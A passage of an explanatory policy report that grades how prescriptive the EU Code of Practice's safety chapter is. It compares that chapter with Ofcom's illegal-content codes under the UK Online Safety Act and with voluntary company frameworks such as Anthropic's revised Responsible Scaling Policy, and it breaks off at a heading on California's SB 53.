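# How prescriptive is the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI?

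## The safety chapter, its legal effect and how to measure prescriptiveness

The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI is a voluntary document that AI companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is one that can perform many kinds of task and that other firms can build into their own products. The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 in three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters concern every company that places such a model on the EU market. The Safety and Security chapter, the longest of the three, concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

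Some parts of the safety chapter give a company exact instructions, such as the number of days it has to file a report. Other parts require the company to have a plan but let it write the plan itself. Judging how prescriptive the chapter is therefore requires a way to grade its parts. It also requires some understanding of the underlying law, because the chapter has no legal force of its own.

### The law behind the chapter

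Article 55 of the AI Act briefly sets out four extra obligations for a provider (a company that develops a general-purpose model and places it on the EU market) whose model carries systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay, and give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity.

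The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. Article 3 of the Act defines them more narrowly. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model. In practice, classification starts with the amount of computation used in training. A model falls into the systemic-risk category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, exceeds this threshold, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University.

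A company that read only the four duties would learn little about what to do. Prović (2025) writes in *From Code to Compliance* that precise rules for a fast-moving technology can be obsolete before anyone applies them, while vague ones leave companies unsure how to comply. The EU's legislators chose broad duties. European standards bodies would normally supply the missing detail in documents called harmonised standards, but these can take years to write, and the duties applied from 2 August 2025.

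A code of practice was the quicker instrument. Article 56 of the EU AI Act gives the job of encouraging such codes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. A code should cover the type, nature and sources of systemic risks, and procedures for assessing, managing and documenting them in proportion to their severity and probability. Thirteen independent experts wrote the text in eleven months, with comments from about a thousand participants. They meant the safety chapter for 5 to 15 providers at a time. Prović counts about 33 models that exceeded the computing threshold in mid-2025, and she treats this as a mismatch. The gap is probably smaller than the two figures suggest, because one provider can have several models.

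### How the chapter works

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues arranged the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* in three levels. Ten Commitments state in general terms what a signatory (a provider that has signed the Code and relies on it) undertakes to do. Thirty-two Measures implement the Commitments. Four Appendices add detail on the risks, on exemptions for models no more dangerous than one already on the market, on model evaluations and on security. The Measures are spread unevenly across the Commitments. The Commitment on reporting to the AI Office has seven, while the one on safety mitigations has one, which is mostly a list of examples.

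The Commitments follow a cycle. A signatory first writes a Framework describing how it assesses and mitigates systemic risk across all its models. For each model it then identifies the systemic risks, including four that the chapter specifies for all signatories. It analyses each risk by gathering background information, testing the model, modelling how the harm could occur and estimating its probability and severity. It compares the result with the acceptance criteria in its Framework. If a risk is not acceptable, the signatory adds safety or security mitigations and starts again from identification. It may proceed only once it has judged the risks acceptable, and it explains that judgement to the AI Office in a Model Report. The signatory must complete the full cycle at least once before putting the model on the market. It runs lighter tests throughout the model's life at points it chooses,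 and their results, or a serious incident, can trigger the full cycle again. The remaining Commitments cover responsibility within the company, incident reports and record-keeping.

### What signing does, and does not do

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as a voluntary tool that the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed as adequate for demonstrating compliance. The legal benefit for signatories is that they can cite their adherence when the AI Office asks how they meet Article 55. However, the chapter's statement of objectives states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so the AI Office could in principle find that a company had followed every Measure and still breached the Act.

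Article 55(2) of the EU AI Act reserves the "presumption of conformity", under which regulators assume that a provider complies, for harmonised standards. CSET therefore overstated the Code's effect when it wrote in July 2025 that the Code offers this presumption to signatories. A provider that neither adheres to an approved code nor complies with a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. A company that refuses to sign therefore still has all four duties, but must work out for itself how to show that it meets them.

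Article 56 originally allowed the Commission to give a code "general validity" throughout the Union by an implementing act, which might have made the Code the only accepted way to comply, for signatories and non-signatories alike. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, removed that power in July 2026. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the assessment. It can still write common rules of its own if the AI Office finds a code inadequate.

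The practical incentives to sign are stronger than the legal ones. The Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty, while companies that do not sign can expect more requests for information. The Commission can also count adherence in a company's favour when it sets a fine.

By September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller firms whose models probably fall well below the systemic-risk threshold, so the safety chapter has no practical effect on them. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other adequate means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and it is not on the list.

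Enforcement began a year after the duties began to apply. Help Net Security reported in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) that the AI Office's powers over providers of general-purpose models, including the power to fine, took effect on 2 August 2026. Article 101 of the Act caps fines at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a company with a turnover of €50 billion would be €1.5 billion. A signatory that ignores a Measure loses its easiest way of proving compliance and invites questions, but the AI Office could fine it only after finding that it had broken Article 55 or another provision of the Act.

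How prescriptive a text is doesn't depend on whether it is voluntary. Article 55 binds every provider of a model with systemic risk but contains almost no specific instructions. Companies can decline to sign the safety chapter, yet it goes into enough detail to include instructions about multi-factor authentication. The discussion below is about how detailed a signatory's commitments are.

### Three expressions that do much of the work

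The safety chapter often uses the word "appropriate". Signatories will take appropriate measures, define appropriate risk tiers and carry out appropriate monitoring. The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something even more innovative. "Best practice" means the methods "accepted amongst providers" of models with systemic risk as the best for assessing and mitigating that risk at a given time. "State of the art" means "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".

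Under these definitions, best practice is a lower standard than the state of the art. If best practice is whatever the providers of advanced models accept as best, then a handful of companies collectively decide what it is. The state of the art is more demanding because it can include research that no company has yet adopted. Where a Measure requires "at least state-of-the-art" methods, as the one on model evaluations does, a signatory cannot defend itself by pointing to what its competitors do. Where a Measure requires only what is appropriate, best practice might be enough. However, Samwald and colleagues wrote in a recital (an introductory paragraph that guides interpretation) that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule the risk out.

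None of the three expressions specifies a method, and what they require changes over time. A test that satisfied the chapter in 2025 could fall short in 2027 even if the text stayed the same.

Under the glossary, "including" introduces a minimum, so a signatory has to cover every item that follows it, and perhaps more. It does not have to cover the items that follow "examples are". Two lists of similar length and tone can therefore impose very different obligations.

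### Rules, outcomes and plans

Scholars of regulation have names for these differences, which food safety illustrates. A regulator can prescribe the action, for instance by requiring dairies to heat milk to 72°C for 15 seconds. It can set an outcome standard, such as a limit on the bacteria in each millilitre of milk, and let the dairy decide how to meet it. Or it can require the firm to manage the risk. Under the hazard analysis system that many food processors must follow, a firm works out where contamination could enter its production line, chooses controls for those points and keeps records. Inspectors review the plan and check whether the firm follows it.

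This last approach is usually called management-based regulation, a term associated with the American scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, who analysed it in the early 2000s. They argue that it makes most sense where firms differ too much for a single rule to suit them all and where the regulator cannot easily measure the result it cares about. Advanced AI meets the second condition more clearly than the first. The firms are few and their models are broadly alike, but the harms are rare and very large, and nobody can verify from outside that a particular safeguard prevented an attack. The technology also changes quickly, which is a further reason to avoid fixed rules.

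A familiar weakness of this approach is that the firm writing the plan also pays for it. CSET makes this point about AI companies' risk thresholds, where it thinks commercial interests could easily interfere with caution. The approach therefore depends heavily on whether the regulator has the staff and expertise to tell a serious plan from one that is only well presented.

On a first reading, most of the chapter is management-based. The Framework is the plan, and the AI Office reviews it. The chapter also has many rules in the strict sense, mainly about deadlines and security. Outcome standards are harder to find. Article 56 provides for key performance indicators "as appropriate", but the final chapter contains none. The requirement that systemic risks be acceptable resembles an outcome standard, but each provider sets the criteria for acceptability.

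### Three questions and four grades

This mixture explains why informed readers can describe the same text differently. Prović, a policy officer at the AI Office writing in her own name, calls the Code more prescriptive than earlier voluntary frameworks, citing its templates, timelines and formal structures. She also observes that it does not specify which safety mitigations a company must use. CSET thinks the measures go far beyond current industry practice, and adds that providers decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable. Each statement is right about some part of the chapter. Asking the same three questions about each part makes the parts easier to compare.

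*Who names the risk or task?* The drafters may name a risk or task that every signatory must address, or they may leave each signatory to identify what needs attention. A signatory left to decide may omit something, whether in good faith or bad.

*Who chooses the measure?* The chapter may require a company to consider a risk but let the company decide how to respond. For example, a company must consider whether its model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but it selects its own safeguards.

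How prescriptive the chapter is depends partly on what a provider must show if it departs from the text. A named measure constrains a provider little if the provider can drop it without explanation, while an open-ended duty can bind quite tightly if the provider has to defend every choice it makes. The chapter includes a general duty of the second kind. Signatories must keep track of their reasons for relying on a particular best practice or state-of-the-art method and give those reasons to the AI Office on request.

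The answers sort the chapter's provisions into four grades.

| Grade | Meaning | Illustration from the chapter | What a provider must show if it departs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed requirement | The text states exactly what the provider must do | Give the AI Office unredacted access to the Framework within five business days of confirming it | That it meets the Act by other adequate means, since the chapter has no substitute |
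| Replaceable measure | The text names a measure, and the provider may use another that achieves the same objective | Filter email for phishing attempts | That the replacement achieves the objective, here a lower risk of social engineering |
| Required process | The provider must carry out a step and decides its content | Develop scenarios of how each systemic risk could materialise | For its choice of content, that the choice is appropriate; for skipping the step, the same as for a fixed requirement |
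| Example | The text mentions a measure without requiring it | Search the web for background information on a risk | Nothing, as long as it still carries out the step that the example illustrates |

Some provisions fit more than one grade. Teams that evaluate a model must have adequate time, which is a required process, and the chapter gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. The figure is not binding, but a company that gave its evaluators four days would probably have to justify it. The methods listed for monitoring a model after release are also examples, but signatories have to take them into account. The chapter also describes an arrangement of internal responsibilities, and a company that adopts it is presumed to have fulfilled the Measure. Other arrangements are possible but don't carry that presumption. In such cases it makes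 sense to grade each clause by its own wording and to note where something labelled an example is more binding than that label suggests.

The grades measure how much discretion the text leaves, but not how much a provision matters. Counting fixed requirements would therefore be misleading, because a signatory's freedom to define acceptable risk affects a model's safety far more than a rule about email filters does. The wording also doesn't determine how the AI Office will interpret it. Under one recital, signatories are to interpret every Commitment and Measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and a supervisor who takes that seriously could treat a popular example as the expected standard.

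## Ofcom's recommended measures under the UK Online Safety Act

The United Kingdom's regulation of social media similarly combines broad legal duties with a code that companies may choose to follow. The *Online Safety Act* (2023) makes online services responsible for dealing with illegal content and content that harms children, and puts Ofcom, the communications regulator, in charge of enforcement. The Act covers search engines and user-to-user services, meaning any internet service on which one person may encounter content that another has created, uploaded or shared, such as Facebook, a small hobby forum or a file-sharing site.

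Section 10 of the Online Safety Act contains the main duties on illegal content for these services. A service must take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering the most serious kinds of illegal content and to mitigate the risks it found in its own risk assessment. It must also minimise how long such content stays online. Like Article 55 of the AI Act, section 10 does not specify what a company must build.

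Ofcom supplies the detail in codes of practice. They are a useful comparison for the EU's safety chapter because Ofcom writes the list of measures itself and specifies which services each one applies to. The timing was also easier for companies than in the EU, because section 51 of the Act delayed the duties until the first codes were in force. For illegal content, that was 17 March 2025.

### From a register of risks to a list of measures

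Ofcom begins by assessing the risks of harm across all the services it regulates and publishing the findings in a register of risks, as section 98 of the Act requires. It then condenses the register, which runs to hundreds of pages, into risk profiles that every service has to consult. The profiles list the harms Ofcom associates with each type of service and with features such as anonymous accounts, livestreaming and encrypted messaging.

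Each service then carries out its own illegal content risk assessment under section 9. It rates each kind of illegal harm by how likely it is to occur on the service and how serious the effects would be. The ratings that matter most for the code are "medium" and "high". Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) list 18 kinds of harm, each tied to specific criminal offences. They range from terrorism and fraud to animal cruelty and cyberflashing (sending someone an unsolicited picture of genitals). Ofcom further divides one of the 18, child sexual exploitation and abuse, into abuse images, web links to such images, and grooming.

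Services have limited discretion over these ratings. Ofcom's *Illegal content duties under the Online Safety Act*, an online guide for companies, refers them to specific guidance on rating the risks of abuse images and grooming. If Ofcom finds that a service has missed or underrated a serious risk, it can issue a formal decision under section 134, and the code then applies as though the service had reached the higher rating itself. Section 23 also requires services to keep written records of their assessments. The largest services must publish a summary by November 2026, according to *Ofcom publishes Register of Categorised Services*, a briefing by the London law firm RPC.

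Ofcom has started to review platforms' risk assessments. MLex's *Tech platforms' online safety risk mitigation examined in UK watchdog's report* (2025) covered Ofcom's first report on them. By then Ofcom had opened investigations into 92 services under the Act as a whole and issued three fines.

Size is the other factor that decides which measures apply. A "large" service has more than 7 million monthly users in the UK, about a tenth of the population. Digital Policy Alert's *Closed consultation on Ofcom Illegal Content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* records that Ofcom proposed this threshold in its first consultation. Ofcom kept it in the final codes, though a few measures use a lower threshold of 700,000. Ofcom averages the monthly figures over six months so that one busy month doesn't change a service's obligations. A service is "multi-risk" if it is at medium or high risk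 of at least two of the 18 kinds of harm.

The consolidated text that Ofcom published in June 2026 contains 44 recommended measures for user-to-user services. It includes amendments that were still going through Parliament. Thirteen of the measures apply to every service, however small and safe. These are mostly basic, such as reviewing suspicious content, letting users complain, and writing clear terms of service. The other 31 depend on some combination of size, risk ratings and features. Separate codes cover search engines and the protection of children from content that is harmful but legal.

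### What section 49 promises

Under section 49(1) of the Online Safety Act, a provider "is to be treated as complying" with a duty if it takes the measures that an Ofcom code recommends for that duty. Section 49(7) limits these to the measures that are relevant to the provider and its service. This gives providers more legal certainty than the EU offers signatories of its Code, because a signatory that follows the whole safety chapter could still be in breach.

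Such a promise only works if both sides can tell whether a company has done what the code describes, which probably explains much of the codes' detail. Schedule 4 of the Act requires measures to be proportionate, technically feasible, and clear and detailed enough for providers to understand what they involve in practice.

A provider may instead choose what the Act calls alternative measures. Under section 50, departing from a code does not by itself expose a provider to legal proceedings. But the provider must keep a written record of what it has done and how it believes this meets the duty. It must also have particular regard to users' freedom of expression and privacy, and record how it did so. Section 49(6) requires Ofcom, when assessing the alternative, to consider whether the measures extend across all the relevant areas of the service and, where appropriate, whether they include safeguards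 for freedom of expression and privacy.

The legal test is whether the provider has met the duty, and the Act does not require an alternative to match the recommended measure point by point. Ofcom's June 2026 statement on new offences is consistent with this reading, as it asked for "alternative effective measures". But Ofcom and the courts must take relevant provisions of a code into account, and the recommended measure is the obvious comparison. A provider whose method caught noticeably less illegal content than Ofcom's would find it hard to argue that the method was adequate.

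Many recommended measures include safeguards for speech and privacy, and a provider that adopts them is also treated as meeting its separate duties on both under section 22. A provider that designs its own method must also show that it meets those duties.

### Hash matching for child sexual abuse images

The measure on hash matching is one of the most technical in the code. Ofcom explains the method as converting a harmful image into a digital fingerprint, or hash, and storing it in a database. Software then compares new uploads with the database to detect the same or similar images. The code specifies perceptual hashing, which gives similar-looking images similar hashes, so a cropped or compressed copy can still match. The method finds only images that experts have already identified.

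In the June 2026 text, Ofcom recommends the measure to three groups of services:

- services at high risk of abuse images with more than 700,000 monthly UK users
- file-storage and file-sharing services at high risk, whatever their size
- large services at medium or high risk

A service in one of these groups should analyse photographs, videos and other visual material that users share publicly, where technically feasible. It should check everything already on the service within a reasonable time, and check new uploads before other users can see them or as soon as practicable afterwards. It should then swiftly take down whatever it detects, or block the upload.

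Most of the text concerns the quality of the system. The hashes must include some from an organisation with expertise in identifying abuse material. That organisation must have arrangements to verify images before adding them to its database, update the database regularly, remove mistakes and keep it secure. Together, the hashes should reflect the full range of images that are illegal in the UK, including indecent images of children that show no sexual activity.

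The service also has to decide how close a match must be. Ofcom frames this as a balance between precision, the share of flagged images that are abuse material, and recall, the share of abuse material that the system flags. Suppose a site contains 1,000 known abuse images and its software flags 950 pictures, of which 900 are abuse images. Its recall is 90% and its precision is about 95%. A looser setting would catch more altered copies but also flag more innocent family photographs, some of which might be reported to the police.

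Ofcom's code sets no figure for the precision or recall of image detection. It lists factors the service should consider, including its level of risk, the share of false positives and how well it can identify them. The service must record how it balanced the two and review that balance at least every six months. Human moderators should check "an appropriate proportion" of detected images. The service decides that proportion, writes the policy down and keeps statistics on the results.

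Ofcom specifies the technology (hash matching), the minimum quality of the database and the frequency of review. It leaves the service to make the judgements that depend on its own data. A company can use an alternative to hash matching only if it is prepared to defend that choice.

### Performance targets for moderators

The measure on performance targets is less demanding. Large or multi-risk services should set content moderation targets that cover at least how quickly they act on illegal content and how accurate their decisions are. They should balance speed against accuracy, record the targets, and track their performance against them. Under a related measure, they should give their moderators enough resources to meet the targets, allowing for surges in demand and for the languages their UK users speak.

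Ofcom does not specify what the targets should be. One service could aim to review reports within six hours and another within three days, and both would have followed the measure as long as they had weighed speed against accuracy. Other parts of the code limit this freedom somewhat, since every service should have systems designed to take down illegal content "swiftly" once it is aware of it, but they do not set a specific time limit either.

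This is management-based regulation, and it is in the same code as the hash matching measure. Several of the governance measures are similar. Large or multi-risk services should have a code of conduct for staff, train the people who design and run the service, and track evidence of new kinds of illegal content. Ofcom names each task but leaves most of the details to the company.

### A file-sharing service with 200,000 users

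For example, a file-sharing service might have 200,000 monthly UK users, be unlikely to attract children, and not recommend content. It might rate its risk of child sexual abuse images as high and its risk of everything else as low. Under the criteria in Ofcom's index, 17 of the 44 measures would apply: the 13 for all services, three on handling complaints and appeals, and hash matching. A forum with the same risks and number of users would be exempt from hash matching, but Ofcom applies the measure to high-risk file-sharing services of any size.

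Small changes to the assessment have large effects on the list.

| The service's ratings | Measures that apply | Hash matching for child abuse images? |
|---|---|---|
| Child abuse images high, all else low | 17 | Yes |
| Child abuse images high, intimate image abuse medium, all else low | 27 | Yes |
| Child abuse images medium, all else low | 16 | No |

Intimate image abuse, in the second row, means sharing sexual pictures of someone without their consent. A medium rating for it makes the service multi-risk, which adds ten measures, including the one on performance targets. A high rating would also add hash matching for intimate images. In the third row, the service has lowered a single rating by one level and no longer has to scan for abuse images. Ofcom's guidance on abuse images is meant to prevent such a rating, and Ofcom could challenge it, but the service makes the initial judgement.

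If the service accepts the high rating, it may still use an AI classifier (software trained to recognise abuse images by their content) instead of hash matching. It would have to record this choice, describe the classifier, and explain how the classifier meets the duties in section 10. It would also have to show that it had considered the people whose files the classifier wrongly flags. Ofcom would check whether the system covered all the relevant parts of the service.

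Unlike hashing, a classifier can find new images that no database contains. But it may also miss known images that a hash would have caught, and it may flag more lawful ones. In practice, the service would probably need test results showing how often each of these happens before it could argue convincingly that its users were adequately protected. If it adopted Ofcom's method, it would not have to make that argument, but it would still have to keep the records the measure requires.

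### Whether the list becomes a ceiling

Suppose the same service finds in its risk assessment that offenders share abuse images in private folders. The hash matching measure covers only content that users share publicly, and Schedule 4 of the Act limits what Ofcom may recommend about scanning. The service must still review any content it has reason to suspect is illegal and take it down if it is, but no measure requires it to search the folders. If it adopts the 17 measures on its list, it counts under section 49 as having met its duties, including the duty to mitigate the risks it has identified.

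Online safety campaigners have objected to this feature since Ofcom published its first drafts. They argue that a safe harbour made of listed measures becomes a ceiling, because a company that follows the list gains nothing in law by doing more, even when its own assessment shows that more is needed. In their view, this leaves the companies with the most data about new harms under the least pressure to act on them. Section 49(1) supports their argument, because it contains no exception for risks that a provider knows about but that no measure addresses.

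Ofcom's online guide tells services to check which measures the code recommends and then to "identify any additional measures that may be appropriate". This advice is sensible, but it is hard to see how Ofcom could enforce it against a service that already qualified for protection under section 49.

The code itself also deals with remaining risk. Every service should name an individual accountable to its most senior governance body, usually the board, for compliance with duties on illegal content and complaints. Ofcom defines accountability as having to explain and justify decisions, including decisions about risks that remain after the service has applied the code's measures. In large services, the board should also review those remaining risks every year. This makes it harder for directors to claim that they didn't know about a risk, but it doesn't require them to act on it.

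Ofcom plans to keep its recommended measures current mainly by adding to them. The codes' introduction commits it to updating them as technology and evidence develop, and it has done so, but the process is slow. Section 41 requires Ofcom to consult a long list of people and bodies, from the Children's Commissioner to experts in human rights. Ofcom then sends the draft to the Secretary of State, who lays it before Parliament for 40 days, and the amendments take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues them. Ofcom deliberately accelerated some measures, including hash matching for intimate images, but they still took well over a year. It consulted on the additions in the spring and summer of 2025 and submitted the amendments on 15 May 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, Ofcom issued them on 9 September, and they came into force on 30 September.

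A catch-all measure requiring services to deal with every risk they find would close the gap more quickly, but it would fit badly with the requirement that measures be clear and detailed. It would also weaken the certainty that makes companies want to follow the code. The campaigners are right about the gap, but closing it would mean either changing the Act or accepting less certainty, as the EU's drafters did.

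### What Ofcom changed in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Ofcom consulted on a package of additional safety measures. It proposed more hash matching, automated tools to detect fraud and content encouraging suicide, new protections for children in livestreams, and sanctions for users who share illegal content. It then finalised the package in stages.

Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), published in May, recommended hash matching to detect intimate image abuse. In June Ofcom added crisis response measures for extraordinary situations in which a surge of illegal or harmful content accompanies a serious threat to public safety. The June text recommends that large services at medium or high risk of the relevant harms have a dedicated channel for law enforcement.

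Most of the remaining decisions came on 16 November 2026. In Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) on additional safety measures, the regulator recommended that certain services:

- use technology that can detect child abuse images nobody has previously identified
- ban users who create, upload or share child sexual exploitation and abuse content
- remove illegal content from children's recommended feeds
- use hash matching to detect terrorist content

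Ofcom also extended hash matching for child abuse images to more services, including pornography sites that host users' uploads. Services that protect only children's accounts from contact by strangers should use highly effective age checks to identify those accounts. CNA's *UK regulator orders tougher action on child abuse material* reported that Ofcom expected the changes to take effect from early 2027, subject to Parliament's approval. Ofcom dropped some proposals, including rules on children's livestreaming, because the government plans to ban under-16s from social media.

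The measure on previously unidentified images will cover all file-sharing services and the largest social media platforms, according to LBC's *Users who generate, upload or share child sexual abuse material*. The file-sharing service in the example above would therefore need both kinds of detection. An AI classifier might then help it meet a recommended measure, whereas in 2026 it could use one only as an alternative to hash matching.

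Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material* reported that Ofcom now wants to go beyond requiring platforms to consider whether automated tools might be appropriate. Ofcom is considering telling certain services to deploy specific technologies that it judges effective, and plans to consult on this in spring 2027. In the terms used for the EU's chapter, this would replace a required process with a named measure.

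Ofcom is also starting to propose numerical deadlines. Following a change in the law, it proposed in late November 2026 that services take down intimate images as soon as reasonably practicable, and no later than 48 hours after someone reports them. Under this proposal, a service could no longer satisfy the code by setting itself a slower target for this one harm.

Ofcom's recommended measures are becoming more prescriptive. Hash matching is a mature technology that many large platforms had adopted before Ofcom recommended it. Ofcom could describe a good system in detail because companies and charities had already built some. It has been slower to prescribe tools for fraud or suicide content, where it still has to work out which technologies are effective.

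### Who decides what under Ofcom's codes

Ofcom's model relies partly on self-assessment, although people often describe it as one in which the regulator writes the rules and companies follow them. Parliament and Ofcom set the list of offences that every service must consider, but each service rates its own risks, and 31 of the 44 measures depend at least partly on a service's ratings, size or features. The safe harbour in section 49 covers the safety, reporting and complaints duties, among others, but not the risk assessment duty in section 9, so it does not extend to the ratings. Ofcom offers guidance on how to do an assessment, but no list of steps that guarantees an adequate one.

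Ofcom chooses the measures but specifies some more precisely than others. For hash matching, it names the technology and specifies the database but leaves the settings to the service. For performance targets, it names only the subjects the targets should cover. A company that wanted to do as little as possible would have far more leeway under the governance and moderation measures than under the image-detection measures.

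The law lets a service replace a recommended measure if it can show in writing that its alternative fulfils the legal duty and respects speech and privacy. In public, Ofcom is less careful to distinguish the recommended measures from legal duties. When it described its enforcement work on intimate images in November 2026, it referred to providers' "duties to have automated technology" for hash matching. It had opened two investigations and was writing to more than 1,000 services. A small company that received such a letter might reasonably conclude that it had no choice, and would probably find it cheaper to install the software than to prove that something else worked as well.

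A service needs the power to depart from a measure only if that measure is on its list. A service that underrates its risks gets a shorter list and doesn't have to justify an alternative to the measures left off. Ofcom will notice only if it examines the risk assessment behind the rating.

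## Self-assessment: company frameworks, California's SB 53 and the EU's platform law

In a self-assessment regime, a company rates its own risks, sets the criteria for judging them and chooses the safeguards. Under Ofcom's codes, the company also rates its own risks, but the regulator writes the list of measures. The company's freedom under self-assessment depends on who else can intervene. Nobody outside the company can enforce the voluntary frameworks that AI developers publish. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, lets the state penalise a developer that breaks its own framework. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further by naming the categories of risk that large online platforms must assess and requiring an outside audit.

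### The Seoul commitments

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, xAI and Zhipu.ai, made voluntary safety commitments. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it measures the risks of its most advanced models and the thresholds at which it would consider severe risks intolerable. The UK government announced that, in the most extreme circumstances, the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

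The strictness of this promise depends on where the threshold is. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a law firm's summary, says that each company decides for itself which risks are intolerable. Companies agreed to take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", but no government has to approve the threshold. A company could therefore keep the promise by choosing a threshold that none of its models was likely to reach.

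Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, eight months before the summit. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic's policy has the longest record of revisions, so it is the best example of what happens when a company can rewrite its own rules.

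### What happened to Anthropic's pause pledge

The original policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model with more dangerous capabilities would need stricter safeguards. Anthropic (2023) said this implied a commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to comply with the safety procedures. A footnote added that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose one.

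Later versions kept the pledge but weakened this condition. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company would still pause training if a new model became too capable for the security in place. But in another footnote, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small, but said it would still acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

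Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the general pledge. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic recommends that developers of models that could help expert teams create novel biological weapons present a strong argument that neither use nor theft of the model would make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic itself promises to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use.

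Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. In the first, it has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It would then delay until it could argue strongly that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and it would delay until its own measures matched theirs. Anthropic decides whether either situation applies. The definition of "highly capable" is also demanding, since the model must be able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

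Anthropic added two transparency measures. It sets itself public safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, though these are not "hard commitments". It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. Version 3.0 requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and omits information readers would need to judge its conclusions.

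The company's main reason for the change was a collective action problem. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) also admitted that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and it thought that no company could implement some of the strongest safeguards alone.

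Williams and Freund at first disliked the new version but came to see it more favourably. They note that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, and they think honesty about its constraints is better than a pledge it would not have kept. They also report a less obvious justification, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

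The collective action problem is real, but any developer can cite it to justify suspending its own rule. If each one does so whenever a competitor seems less careful, the frameworks will constrain them least when competition is fiercest. In Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, Chris Painter, a director at the AI testing organisation METR, welcomed the risk reporting but warned of a related "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company gradually rationalises accepting more danger.

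Under a voluntary framework, the company is the answer to all three questions used to grade the EU's chapter. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, Anthropic names the risks and chooses the measures. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic set up. Anthropic publishes the new text and a log of changes by the day the new version takes effect. No regulator can reject it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy, though readers could easily get the impression that it had bound itself.

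By 8 July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, the fifth version in under five months. Some of these revisions added constraints. Version 3.2, for example, let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers (Anthropic 2026, list of updates).

A company can also be more cautious than its policy requires. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next major model in November 2026 by at least six weeks to improve its security and safeguards. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) described the decision as a pause in general releases. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said no incident had prompted the delay. The delay was a substantial step in a competitive industry, but it was voluntary, and the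 company could end it whenever it chose.

### California's SB 53

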